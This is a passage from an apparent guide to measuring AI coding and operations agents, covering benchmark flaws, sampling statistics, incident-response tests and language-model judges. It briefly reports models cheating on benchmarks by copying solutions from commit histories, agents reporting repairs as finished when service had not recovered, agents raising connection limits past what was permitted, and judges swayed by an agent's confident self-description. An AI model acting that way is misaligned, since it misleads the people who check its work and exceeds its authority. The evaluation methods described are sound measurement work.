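Even a careful survival figure measures how much code was changed, not how much was wrong. Engineers rewrite correct code to add features, and they leave wrong code in place when nobody reads it. Code may also survive because nobody understands it well enough to change it.

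Incidents are closer to real harm, but He and colleagues had no data on them. Incidents are also too rare to be useful for judging a small number of changes. If one change in 1,000 causes an incident, a company that merges 200 agent changes has an 82% chance of seeing none.

### Choosing the denominator

An agent's measured accuracy depends on which runs the company counts, as well as on how it labels a change correct. Suppose engineers start 300 runs, of which 240 finish and 200 propose a change, and 170 of those changes are correct. Accuracy is 85% if the company counts only runs that propose a change, 71% if it counts all finished runs, and 57% if it counts every run started.

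| Denominator | Accuracy | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All 300 runs | 57% | If I hand over a task, will I get a correct change? |
| The 240 finished runs | 71% | If the agent says it is done, do I have a correct change? |
| The 200 proposed changes | 85% | How far can I trust the change in front of me? |

Someone should examine the 100 runs that proposed nothing before counting them as failures. In some, the engineer may have wanted only an explanation, and in others, the agent may have correctly reported that there was no bug.

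Measuring accuracy over all opened pull requests instead of only merged ones can reverse a comparison between agents. In Kraishan's data, 87.5% of Copilot's merged pull requests went 90 days without a revert, against 85.5% of Devin's, a difference small enough to be chance. But projects merged only 43% of the pull requests Copilot opened and 54% of Devin's. Multiplying the two rates suggests that about 38% of Copilot's pull requests and 46% of Devin's were merged and not reverted within 90 days.

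Results also depend on the unit of measurement. Cynthia and colleagues found that some agents' pull requests contained more quality issues than others', but the differences largely disappeared when they divided the number of issues by the amount of code changed. The 2.09 figure from He and colleagues rises to 2.31 if they count merged pull requests per engineer, including months without any. Their preferred estimate of how much AI use itself contributed is lower, at 1.46, because it compares adopters with colleagues in the same month.

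A stricter definition of success can change the measured accuracy even more. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among users with at least intermediate knowledge of their task, 91–92% of sessions achieved at least partial success, but only 28–33% achieved "verified" success, which required hard evidence such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's confirmation. Both ranges exclude the 7.7% of sessions that had no clear goal.

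The strict figure probably leaves out successes that left no evidence, while the lenient one includes work that was only partly done. Both also depend on how a language model interprets the transcript. Anthropic notes that managers' slightly higher verified rate may be partly due to a habit of saying when they get what they asked for.

### Why a public benchmark score does not answer the question

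Companies often choose an agent by its score on a public benchmark, a set of tasks with automatic grading. SWE-bench Verified, long the standard coding benchmark, has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a bug report or feature request and the code from before the original fix. Its patch counts as correct if it passes tests that the agent can't see.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of all the audited problems, the tests required details that the description didn't mention, such as a function called `get_annotation`. In another 18.8%, the tests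 checked for functionality beyond what was described; for example, one problem described a single bug, but its tests covered three.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a model had struggled with. It does imply that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are flawed. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated the benchmark's error rate at 5% to 10%.

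Memorisation, by contrast, raises scores. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning recalled a parameter from the project's later release notes, which the hidden tests required but the description did not.

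OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. AI agents and researchers judged 200 tasks (27.4%) broken in one review, and software engineers judged 249 (34.1%) broken in a separate review. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall. A LessWrong forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reports another full audit, which found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

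The leading score of 80.3% represents 587 passed tasks, but only 531 tasks are sound by the first count and 482 by the second. At least 56 of the passes, and perhaps more than 100, therefore came from broken tasks. Some of these tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models cheated by copying solutions from the projects' commit histories.

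A project may still reject a patch that passes sound tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked four active maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had previously merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

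METR used that 68% as the baseline for its comparison. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automated pass rate, and they would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. Their reasons included poor style, damage to other code and failure to fix the bug.

METR does not interpret this as a fixed limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no chance to respond to feedback, and the newest model in the study dates from late 2025. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally use.

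A company's own work also differs from the benchmark. The original fixes in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average, in public Python code. A company has private code and its own harness, and its engineers guide the agent as it works. In Anthropic's data, 15% of novices' sessions reached verified success, about half the rate for more knowledgeable users of the same product. A benchmark score can't reflect that difference because no user takes part in the test.

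### Judging a random sample

A company needs to judge its own agents' work, and it can do so by checking a random sample of changes. For example, it could draw 200 proposed changes at random from the last quarter and have experienced engineers check each one against a written standard, taking more time than ordinary review allows. If they judge 170 correct, the estimated accuracy is 85%.

Another random sample would have given a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of true accuracies that are reasonably compatible with the sample. With *p* = 0.85, *n* = 200 and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

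```
centre     = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)                  = 0.843
half-width = z · √(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)     = 0.049
```

The interval runs from about 79% to 89%. The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*·√(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), gives nearly the same answer here but fails for small samples with extreme results. If all 20 changes in a sample are correct, the textbook formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while Wilson's runs from 84% to 100%.

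| Sample | Judged correct | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 (85%) | 64% to 95% |
| 200 | 170 (85%) | 79% to 89% |
| 800 | 680 (85%) | 82% to 87% |

Quadrupling the sample from 200 to 800 only halves the width, so very precise figures are expensive.

The interval assumes the changes are independent. If 40 of the 200 came from one large migration and share the same mistake, they provide little more information than a single change, and the true uncertainty is greater. The analyses of Devin's code had the same problem.

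The interval also doesn't account for mistakes by the engineers who judge the changes. Suppose they approve 97% of correct changes but also 30% of wrong ones. If they approve 85% of the agent's changes, its true accuracy is (0.85 − 0.30) / (0.97 − 0.30), or 82%. A company can estimate these error rates by slipping in changes with known faults and by having two people judge some changes independently. Two of Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' annotators independently judged 50 possible repairs and agreed on 45.

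### Repeat reliability

An average also doesn't show whether an agent will succeed every time. If it succeeds in 90% of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of five successes in a row is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. An engineer who gives it five unrelated tasks a week can expect at least one failure in about two weeks out of five.

Repeating the same task can give a different result, because some tasks are harder than others. All three agents in this table succeed in 90% of runs on average:

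| How success varies between tasks | Chance of five successes in a row on a randomly chosen task |
|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 59% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 66% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% |

An agent that always fails the same tasks is the easiest kind to manage if the company can identify those tasks. One run per task isn't enough to identify them, but running a selection of tasks five times each shows whether an agent fails the same ones every time.

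Some benchmarks report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes the tests. For the first agent in the table, pass@5 is 99.999%. That figure is useful when someone can reliably pick the correct attempt from the five, but not when the company deploys the agent's first attempt.

### Sampling by task type and risk

A simple random sample may contain very few of the changes that matter most. Suppose agents propose 1,000 changes in a month, and 50 of them affect billing, access rights or stored customer data. A random sample of 200 would include about ten of these. If eight were correct, the Wilson interval would run from 49% to 94%, which is too wide to guide a decision.

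Stratified sampling divides the changes into groups and draws a separate random sample from each. The company can then check more of the risky changes without checking more changes in total.

| Group | Changes in the month | Checked | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation, tests and routine updates | 700 | 80 | 76 (95%) |
| Ordinary features and bug fixes | 250 | 70 | 56 (80%) |
| Billing, access rights and customer data | 50 | 50 | 35 (70%) |

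The last column adds up to 167 correct out of 200, or 83.5%, but this understates overall accuracy because the sample overrepresents risky changes. Weighting each group by its share of the month's work corrects for this and gives 0.70 × 95% + 0.25 × 80% + 0.05 × 70% = 90%, with a margin of about four points either way.

The groups should be based on facts known before anyone judges the result, such as the files a change touches or the type of task. Sorting by how confident the agent sounded in its closing message would let the agent influence how closely people check its work. Separate figures for each group also make comparisons over time less sensitive to changes in the mix of tasks.

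In this example, a company that looked only at the overall 90% would miss that three in ten changes to billing, access rights and customer data were wrong. The company could reasonably let agents update documentation with light review while requiring a specialist to approve every change in the riskiest group.

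## How is the accuracy of an operations agent measured?

An operations agent works on systems that customers are using, often during a failure. Suppose the subscription company's checkout page starts failing at seven on a Friday evening, and monitoring sends 60 alerts in ten minutes. An hour earlier, a configuration change cut the payment service's limit on database connections from 100 to 10. An operations agent could decide which alerts need attention (triage), work out what caused the failure (diagnosis), and propose or carry out a repair. Each job needs its own measure, because an agent can do one well and fail at another.

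All three are harder to measure than coding. A company may merge hundreds of agent patches in a quarter but have only 12 serious incidents. If the agent diagnoses nine of them correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 47% to 91%. Waiting for more incidents only partly solves this, because each incident differs from the last and the systems change in the meantime.

People also disagree about causes. One engineer might blame Friday's failure on the configuration change and another on the missing check that let it through, and both would be partly right. An operations agent's mistakes also do more harm than a coding agent's. A wrong patch does no harm while it waits for review, but restarting the wrong database can turn a partial failure into a total one.

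### Triage: precision, recall and the base rate

*Precision* is the share of the agent's flags that were right. *Recall* is the share of the important alerts that it flagged. Suppose that 2% of a company's alerts matter, and that its agent catches 90% of those while also flagging 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 alerts:

| | Alert matters | Alert doesn't matter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent flags it | 180 | 490 | 670 |
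| Agent dismisses it | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Recall is 90%, but precision is 180 out of 670, or about 27%. Nearly three in four flags are false alarms because unimportant alerts outnumber important ones 49 to 1, so even a small error rate on them produces many false alarms. Catching every important alert would raise precision only to 29%, while flagging 1% of unimportant alerts instead of 5% would raise it to 65%.

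Overall accuracy is a poor measure here. The agent classifies 94.9% of alerts correctly, while a script that dismisses everything scores 98%.

Whether 27% is good enough depends on what happens after the agent flags an alert. An engineer who reads 670 alerts instead of 10,000 saves a lot of time. But if every flag wakes someone at night or starts an automatic repair, the same agent is disruptive or dangerous.

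Precision is easy to check because someone reviews the flagged alerts anyway. Measuring recall requires reviewing the dismissed alerts too, and a random sample of 500 would contain about one that mattered. Working backwards from customer complaints and known incidents finds more of the misses, but not the ones nobody noticed.

The company should also count incidents as well as alerts. An agent that flags 59 of Friday's 60 alerts looks excellent, but the one it dismissed might be the only sign of a separate fault. Grouping alerts by fault is hard in itself. Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*, ran three test applications with several faults active at once, and between 39% and 76% of the alerts in each were compatible with more than one fault. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping live services running.)

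### Diagnosis: did the agent name the right cause?

An agent that advises an engineer can give a ranked list of possible causes. If the true cause comes first in 20 of 40 incidents and second or third in another 10, the agent's top-1 accuracy is 50% and its top-3 accuracy is 75%. Top-3 accuracy is useful when a person will check the list, but an agent that acts on its own diagnosis should be judged by its top-1 accuracy.

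*How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) describes the task in OpenRCA, a benchmark from 2025. Within a 30-minute window of recorded metrics, logs and traces, the agent must identify one or two root causes, each with the component, the reason and the time the fault began. OpenRCA's own agent often left some of the files unread and tended to pick the first anomaly it found.

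Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, saw the same behaviour on live test systems. When they added brief, harmless disturbances unrelated to the fault, the share of failures that Claude Code diagnosed correctly fell from 72.6% to 62.6%. Testing without such disturbances would therefore overstate how well the agent diagnoses faults on systems that have them.

An agent can also name too many causes, which Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026) penalises. The benchmark gives an agent a snapshot of a failed system that runs on Kubernetes, software that spreads applications across many machines in small units called pods. The agent submits a list of the components responsible. It scores zero if it misses any true cause, and otherwise its score is the share of its list that is correct. For example, an agent that names the only true cause along with two symptoms scores a third.

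Longer investigations didn't help in this test. GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns per task and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) explains that agents that investigate too much tend to add side effects of the fault, or the tool that planted it, to their lists.

An agent can name the right cause by guessing. *Cloud-OpsBench*, by Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), tests whether the agent has also collected the evidence needed to confirm its answer. Engineers need that evidence to decide whether to act on a diagnosis. GPT-5 named the right cause without it in 33.1% of cases on one application and 29.4% on another.

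### Repair: restored service without side effects

If the agent restarts the payment service on Friday evening, the stuck connections close, customers can pay again and the alerts stop. Ten minutes later, all ten permitted connections are in use and checkout fails again.

Some tests would have counted that restart as a success. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIOpsLab, another benchmark from 2025, passes a repair if every service is running afterwards, and that IBM's ITBench passes it when the alert clears. Clark and colleagues report that a script that only keeps restarting pods can pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems.

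Diagnosis and repair need separate scores, because a successful repair does not prove that the agent's diagnosis was correct. In SREGym, which checks both that the fault is gone and that the system is healthy, agents repaired between 22% and 62% of the failures they had misdiagnosed. Some matched a familiar symptom to a standard remedy. Others found that the failure persisted and revised their diagnosis, as a good engineer would.

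Fu and colleagues use a stricter test, in which a repair has to pass every check. Their 20 tasks run on three applications with simulated customers. After the agent reports that it has finished, the test measures successful requests, response times and errors for three minutes of new traffic. It also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, and checks that the agent made only permitted changes and left protected data intact.

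The agent carried out every action in the reference solution in 1,638 attempts, but only 59% of these passed. In 340 of the failures, the service had not recovered when the agent reported success, often because a backlog or corrupted records remained. Another 329 failed a safety check. In 38 of those, the agent corrected the size of a connection pool and then raised it past the permitted limit.

Tian and colleagues measure harm by comparing each run with one without an agent. They add up the customer requests that failed or took longer than 2.5 seconds, weighted by traffic. The worst result was 150.5% of the total without an agent, so customers would have been better off if the agent had done nothing. The best was 77.4%, but that agent completed no verified repairs. Its actions may have eased symptoms without removing faults, or the difference may be due to chance, since each figure averages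 only three runs.

### What the main test environments show now

The first results for operations agents were poor. In *ITBench*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2025) reported that agents resolved 13.8% of the site reliability scenarios, a figure that is now out of date. DZone notes that these scenarios are based on real incidents in IBM's online products, which makes ITBench more realistic than an arbitrary set of planted faults.

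Its successor, ITBench-AA, tests only diagnosis from recorded data, so its scores aren't comparable with the earlier benchmark's. When ITBench-AA launched in May 2026, the best model scored 47%. The leader in Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* has since reached 56.2%. *DataTrace* (2026) reports that even strong models solve well under half of the cases in OpenRCA.

| Environment | Size | What counts as success | Recent best result |
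|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA | 335 recorded cases | Naming the component, reason and start time | Well under half |
| ITBench-AA | 59 snapshots | Naming every cause, with a penalty for extras | 56.2% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| AIOpsLab and ITBench problems, rerun in SREGym | 34 live problems | Correct diagnosis and repair in the same run | 63.7% (Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| New kinds of failure in SREGym | 13 live problems | The same | 28.2% without added disturbances, 48.7% with them (Claude Code) |
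| Incident-Arena | 20 live tasks | Lasting repair with no side effects | 64.3% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| SRE-Marathon | About 60 overlapping faults per run | Points for grouping alerts, diagnosis and repair | 41.3 out of 100 (Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5) |

Percentages from different environments aren't comparable because each environment counts success differently. The two SREGym rows share a method, and they suggest that agents handle familiar application faults much better than failing disks or problems with several interacting causes. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 13 new problems, and the rise when the researchers added disturbances is probably noise. Clark and colleagues used models from early 2026, which newer ones have overtaken.

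SRE-Marathon comes closest to simulating a continuous on-call shift. Every two minutes, the agent reads the alerts so far and decides what to do. For each fault, the agent earns a third of a point for grouping the alerts correctly, a third for the right diagnosis and a third for a repair. Each stage counts only if the earlier ones succeeded. Attempting a forbidden action halves the score for the whole run.

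No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in the main test. The conditions were deliberately harsh, with about six faults active at once and each lasting only four to twelve minutes, and the researchers used two inexpensive models. More important for a company, a script of fixed rules, with no language model, scored 33.5 and beat all but one of the agents' best results. A company should therefore test its existing scripts alongside any agent it is considering.

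People still outperform automated systems in at least one field, database administration. Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

### Scoring an agent that declines to answer

Sometimes an agent should hand the incident to an engineer, or report that nothing is wrong. Scoring by plain accuracy discourages both. ITBench-AA, for example, gives zero for either a wrong diagnosis or an empty one, so an unsure agent loses nothing by guessing.

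A company can instead give one point for a right answer, nothing for handing over, and minus *c* points for a wrong answer. If the agent has a probability *p* of being right, answering is worthwhile on average when:

```
p − c(1 − p) > 0,   that is,   p > c / (1 + c)
```

If one wrong diagnosis costs as much as four right ones save, *c* is 4 and the agent should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. Two invented agents show how much this changes over 100 incidents:

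| | Right | Wrong | Handed over | Accuracy over all incidents | Accuracy when it answers | Score with *c* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 60% | −100 |
| Agent B | 50 | 10 | 40 | 50% | 83% | 10 |

The right value of *c* depends on what the agent is allowed to do. A wrong suggestion might waste ten minutes of an engineer's time, while a wrong restart might stop sales for an hour. The company also has to report how often the agent answers, because an agent that hands every incident to a person never makes a mistake.

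A test can measure whether an agent recognises false alarms only if it includes some. Of the 13 benchmarks that Fu and colleagues compare, including their own, only ORCA-bench fully meets this requirement, with 195 cases without a fault and 884 with one. The weakest model tested on it invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports.

### Shadow operation on live incidents

There is little published evidence of how accurate operations agents are on real incidents. Tian and colleagues list products from Amazon, Microsoft and Resolve AI among the systems in use, but tested none of these three. Clark and colleagues mention that the releases of two commercial agents, Devin Oncall and Datadog's Scout 1.0, used SREGym, which tests agents on planted faults rather than customers' incidents.

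A company can gather its own evidence through shadow operation, in which the agent proposes a response, people carry out their own, and someone later compares the two. On Friday evening, the agent would receive the same alerts as the engineers but have read-only access. At 7:06 it would record a diagnosis and a proposed repair, restoring the limit of 100 connections. At 7:25 the engineers would reach the same conclusion and make the change themselves.

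The comparison is fair only if neither side copies the other. The agent must not read the engineers' chat, and its diagnosis should count only if it came before their first change, since the system's response to that change is a clue to the cause. The engineers should write down their diagnosis before they see the agent's. Withholding a correct diagnosis until then may prolong an outage, so a company may decide to reveal it early in severe incidents and exclude those incidents from the agreement figures.

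An agent's rate of agreement with engineers can differ from its accuracy. Suppose they agree on the diagnosis in 28 of 40 incidents, and a later review finds that the agent was right in three of the 12 disputes. If the 28 shared diagnoses were all correct, the agent's accuracy is 31 out of 40, or 78%. The review should re-examine some of the shared diagnoses too, because people and agents can both mistake the most obvious cause for the real one.

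Shadow operation can't show whether an agent's proposed repair would have worked, because nobody carries it out. Engineers can try the repair on a copy of the system and check each proposed command against a list of permitted actions. An agent that proposes nothing harmful in 40 incidents could still have a true rate of harmful proposals of about 7%.

Honeycomb's *Your Questions About AI Agents and Production Feedback Answered* recommends comparing an agent's assessments with what happened, and gradually widening its authority on that basis. This is a vendor's opinion, offered without data, but the comparison needs only records that shadow operation already produces. For example, a company could let the agent restore connection limits on its own while people still approve every change to a database.

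### Replaying past incidents

Shadow operation is slow when incidents are rare. Replay is faster. The company gives the agent the alerts, logs and configuration from an old incident, up to the moment when the engineers began work, and asks for a diagnosis. The company can replay 50 old incidents in a day and repeat them with each new version of the agent.

However, recorded data can't show how the system would respond if the agent sent a test request or restarted a service, so replay tests diagnosis but not repair. Clark and colleagues argue that snapshots also leave out much of the skill of diagnosis, which lies in forming a hypothesis and probing the system to test it.

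The greater danger is that the agent may already have seen the answer. After Friday's failure, someone writes a report titled "Checkout outage caused by connection limit" and saves it in the company wiki. An agent that searches the wiki during a replay will find it. The answer may also appear in the ticket's edited title, the fix's commit message, or an alert rule written to catch the problem next time. If the company published the report, the model may have learned the answer in training, and restricting the agent's tools can't remove it.

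A careful replay therefore restores every source to its state at the time of the incident, including the wiki, the tickets and the code. Fu and colleagues take similar precautions in their live tests by planting new faults in publicly available applications and blocking the agent from code-hosting sites. In a company's own archive, the incidents least likely to have leaked are those that happened after the model's training data ends.

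As a check, the company can run each replay a second time with only the opening alert and no logs, metrics or configuration. If the agent still names the connection limit, it is either remembering the report or guessing a common cause, so that incident is a poor test of its ability to diagnose.

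## How far can a language model grade an agent's work?

If a careful check of one change takes half an hour, 200 changes take 100 hours, and the agents in the earlier example propose 1,000 changes a month. Checking how an agent worked takes longer than checking what it delivered. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, explains that a person can grade the result by looking at one final state, but may have to follow hundreds of steps, each dependent on the ones before, to grade the process.

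Many companies use a *judge*, a language model that grades an agent's output or trajectory. A judge can grade every run, but the company needs to know how often the judge's grades are wrong and whether they tend to be too high or too low.

### Building a judge and measuring its errors

The first step is to write down the criteria. "Is this a good patch?" leaves the standard up to the judge. More specific questions work better, such as whether the change meets the request in every case it covers and whether the new test fails without the change. For the subscription fix, the criterion that would expose the error is that access ends at midnight in each customer's own time zone. Somebody has to know that before the judge can check it.

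Next, people label a random sample of past changes without seeing the judge's grades. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts independently labelled 100 trajectories using the same information as the judge, so the comparison tests only the judge's skill. A company that wants to know whether the work is correct should instead let its engineers look at anything they like, so that the comparison also counts faults the judge missed for lack of information.

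The company can use some of the labelled changes to improve the judge's prompt, but it has to measure the judge's errors on others. Suppose it sets aside 200 changes for this, with these results:

| | Engineers: correct | Engineers: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 152 | 12 | 164 |
| Judge rejects | 8 | 28 | 36 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The judge accepts 152 of the 160 correct changes, so its *sensitivity* is 95%. It rejects 28 of the 40 wrong changes, so its *specificity* is 70%. The company can then use the judge on new changes and periodically repeat the measurement with fresh labels.

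The judge agrees with the engineers on 90% of changes but accepts three in ten of the wrong ones. This is its main weakness, and a single agreement figure would hide it. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

### How well do judges agree with people?

Some recent language-model judges of agent trajectories agree with people almost as well as people agree with each other. In *ClawTrack* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 50 turns of agents' work on four aspects of process. Its kappa with the average scores of three experts was 0.851, compared with 0.874 among the experts themselves. Agreement was slightly lower on whether the agent had checked its result sufficiently, which is more a matter of opinion.

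Other results are weaker or harder to interpret. *iOSWorld* (2026) compared a judge with four people who graded 128 runs by a phone agent, and the judge's agreement with each person had a kappa of at least 0.64. Larger judges and judges from the same model family as the agent did no better. GPT-5.4 rejected too many runs. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 for a judge with written notes on what a correct run should achieve, but the paper counts ambiguous cases as agreement, which inflates these figures.

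None of these three studies tested judges on software patches. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) asked eight models whether 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions were correct. GPT-4-turbo did best but was still often wrong, though newer models have since replaced it.

*CodeJudgeBench* (2025) tests language-model judges on pairs of answers to programming tasks, one correct and one wrong. Picking the better of two answers is a different job from deciding whether a single patch is correct. *SWE-RM* (2025), which trains a model to grade patches without running them, argues that earlier work mostly tested whether such graders could pick the best of several attempts, but that a grader also needs to classify each patch accurately and give realistic confidence scores.

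### Confident wording, order and related models

Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, used the CodeJudgeBench pairs to test whether irrelevant descriptions change a judge's choice. They left the code alone and added a note about the two candidates, such as one describing the first as confident in tone and the second as hesitant. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B, a small open model, picked the correct code:

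| Description of the first candidate | Accuracy when the first is correct | Accuracy when the second is correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 75.4% |
| Confident, constructive tone | 76.4% | 66.9% |
| Refined revision | 76.7% | 65.5% |
| Extended, highly detailed | 57.6% | 80.2% |

The notes about tone and revision made the judge more likely to choose the first candidate, whether or not it was correct. The note about length made the judge less likely to choose it, although judges of ordinary text tend to favour longer answers. Even without a note, accuracy depended on which candidate came first, as the first row shows.

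Descriptions of code can also sway larger models. A GPT judge's accuracy at picking the correct unit test fell from 77.5% to 62.5% when a note described that test as having "rich formatting and engaging trivia". These experiments changed only the descriptions, so they don't show how judges respond to code that is actually longer or better formatted.

Agents' messages often contain similar cues, such as "I have carefully verified this fix". A company can reduce the effect of these cues by giving the judge the patch and the test results but not the agent's account of them. When the judge compares two patches, the company can run the comparison again with the order swapped and discard inconsistent answers.

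Judges can also favour related models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to models from their own family. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measured judges' bias towards their own medical answers by comparing how each judge ranked its answer with how other judges ranked it. Hiding which model wrote the answer removed only about 8% of the bias.

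*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found similar favouritism on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, even when judges graded against specific criteria. The bias was strongest for outputs that the judge recognised as its own. A high score for a related model doesn't prove bias, because that model's work may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that studies have to separate preference from quality, for example by using tasks with verifiable answers.

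### What the judge can see

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested judges on a simulated customer-support desk, using 300 runs that were correct except for one planted fault and 100 runs with no faults. Four of the six types of fault, such as issuing a refund without checking eligibility, left the final reply unchanged.

A judge that was given only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with each of those four types of fault. It had detected none of the faults, because the replies were identical to those in the corresponding clean runs, and it flagged the clean runs just as often. A company testing its own judge with planted faults should therefore also run it on the same work without the faults.

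When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 of those faults and none of the 100 clean runs. Both the extra information and the instruction helped. When the model saw every step but had to assess only the reply, the gap between its flag rates on faulty and clean runs was 69 percentage points instead of 100. Even when told to check each step, the model missed most of the invented promises that Mohammadi had added to replies. A smaller model flagged every clean run.

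A hundred clean runs are too few to approve a judge for blocking real work. A judge that raises no false alarms in 100 clean runs could still have an actual false-alarm rate of 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs were faulty, only 55% of its flags would be right. For the judge that saw only replies, only 9% would be right.

OpenAI reports that its automated code reviewer had better recall and precision when it could look beyond the patch by searching the whole repository and running code. Trębacz (2025) reports in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that the reviewer checks every internal pull request at OpenAI and that developers react positively more than 80% of the time. Developers can like a comment without checking it, so this figure doesn't measure accuracy. The same model also writes the code, which makes shared misunderstandings more likely.

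Running code requires a working environment for each task, and *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) warns that the resulting tests can be brittle. Judging without running anything takes fewer resources, but style can influence it more easily. *Dockerless* (2026) describes an intermediate approach in which the judge explores the repository with tools before grading a patch but doesn't need an environment to run the code.

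In the subscription case, a judge given only the patch would find one extra day and a passing test. With access to the repository, it could open the file that defines when a contract ends. If it could also run code, it could check when a customer in Tokyo loses access.

### Correcting the acceptance rate

Suppose the judge from the first table now grades 2,000 further changes and accepts 80% of them. As with the engineers' approval rate earlier, the company has to correct this figure for mistakes in both directions to estimate the agent's accuracy. If θ is the true share of correct changes:

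```
observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)
```

The first term covers correct changes that the judge accepts, and the second covers wrong changes that it accepts. Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which statisticians first used for imperfect medical tests:

```
true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
          = (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1)
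          = 0.50 / 0.65
          = 77%
```

This judge overstates an agent's accuracy when the true figure is below about 86% and understates it when the true figure is higher. It also understates changes in accuracy. If true accuracy fell by ten percentage points, the acceptance rate would fall by only 6.5.

The denominator measures how well the judge separates correct changes from wrong ones. For a judge that accepts 90% of correct changes and 80% of wrong ones, the denominator is 0.10, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of ten points in the estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction is unstable for such judges.

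The 77% is also uncertain because the company estimated the judge's error rates from a sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate. Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of changes the judge graded, *q₁* is sensitivity, *q₀* is specificity, and *m₁* and *m₀* are the numbers of correct and wrong changes in the labelled sample:

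```
           p(1−p)/n + (1−θ)²·q₀(1−q₀)/m₀ + θ²·q₁(1−q₁)/m₁
variance = ─────────────────────────────────────────────────
                           (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²
```

With *n* = 2,000, *m₁* = 160 and *m₀* = 40, the 95% interval runs from 70% to 84%. If the company treated the error rates as exact, the interval would be misleadingly narrow, from 74% to 80%. Specificity, which the company estimated from only 40 wrong changes, contributes the most uncertainty.

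Grading more changes with the judge barely narrows the interval, because the uncertainty in its error rates remains. The 200 human labels alone give a narrower interval, from 74% to 85%. If the true accuracy is 77% and the judge recognises correct and wrong changes equally well, it would have to be right about 88% of the time before the corrected estimate was better than one from the calibration labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges against people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and none reached the equivalent threshold.

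*Prediction-powered inference* combines a few human labels with many machine ones more efficiently. It starts with the human result and adjusts it according to how the judge's acceptance rate differs between the labelled sample and the other changes:

```
estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate elsewhere − judge's rate in sample)
         = 80% + 0.64 × (80% − 82%)
         = 79%
```

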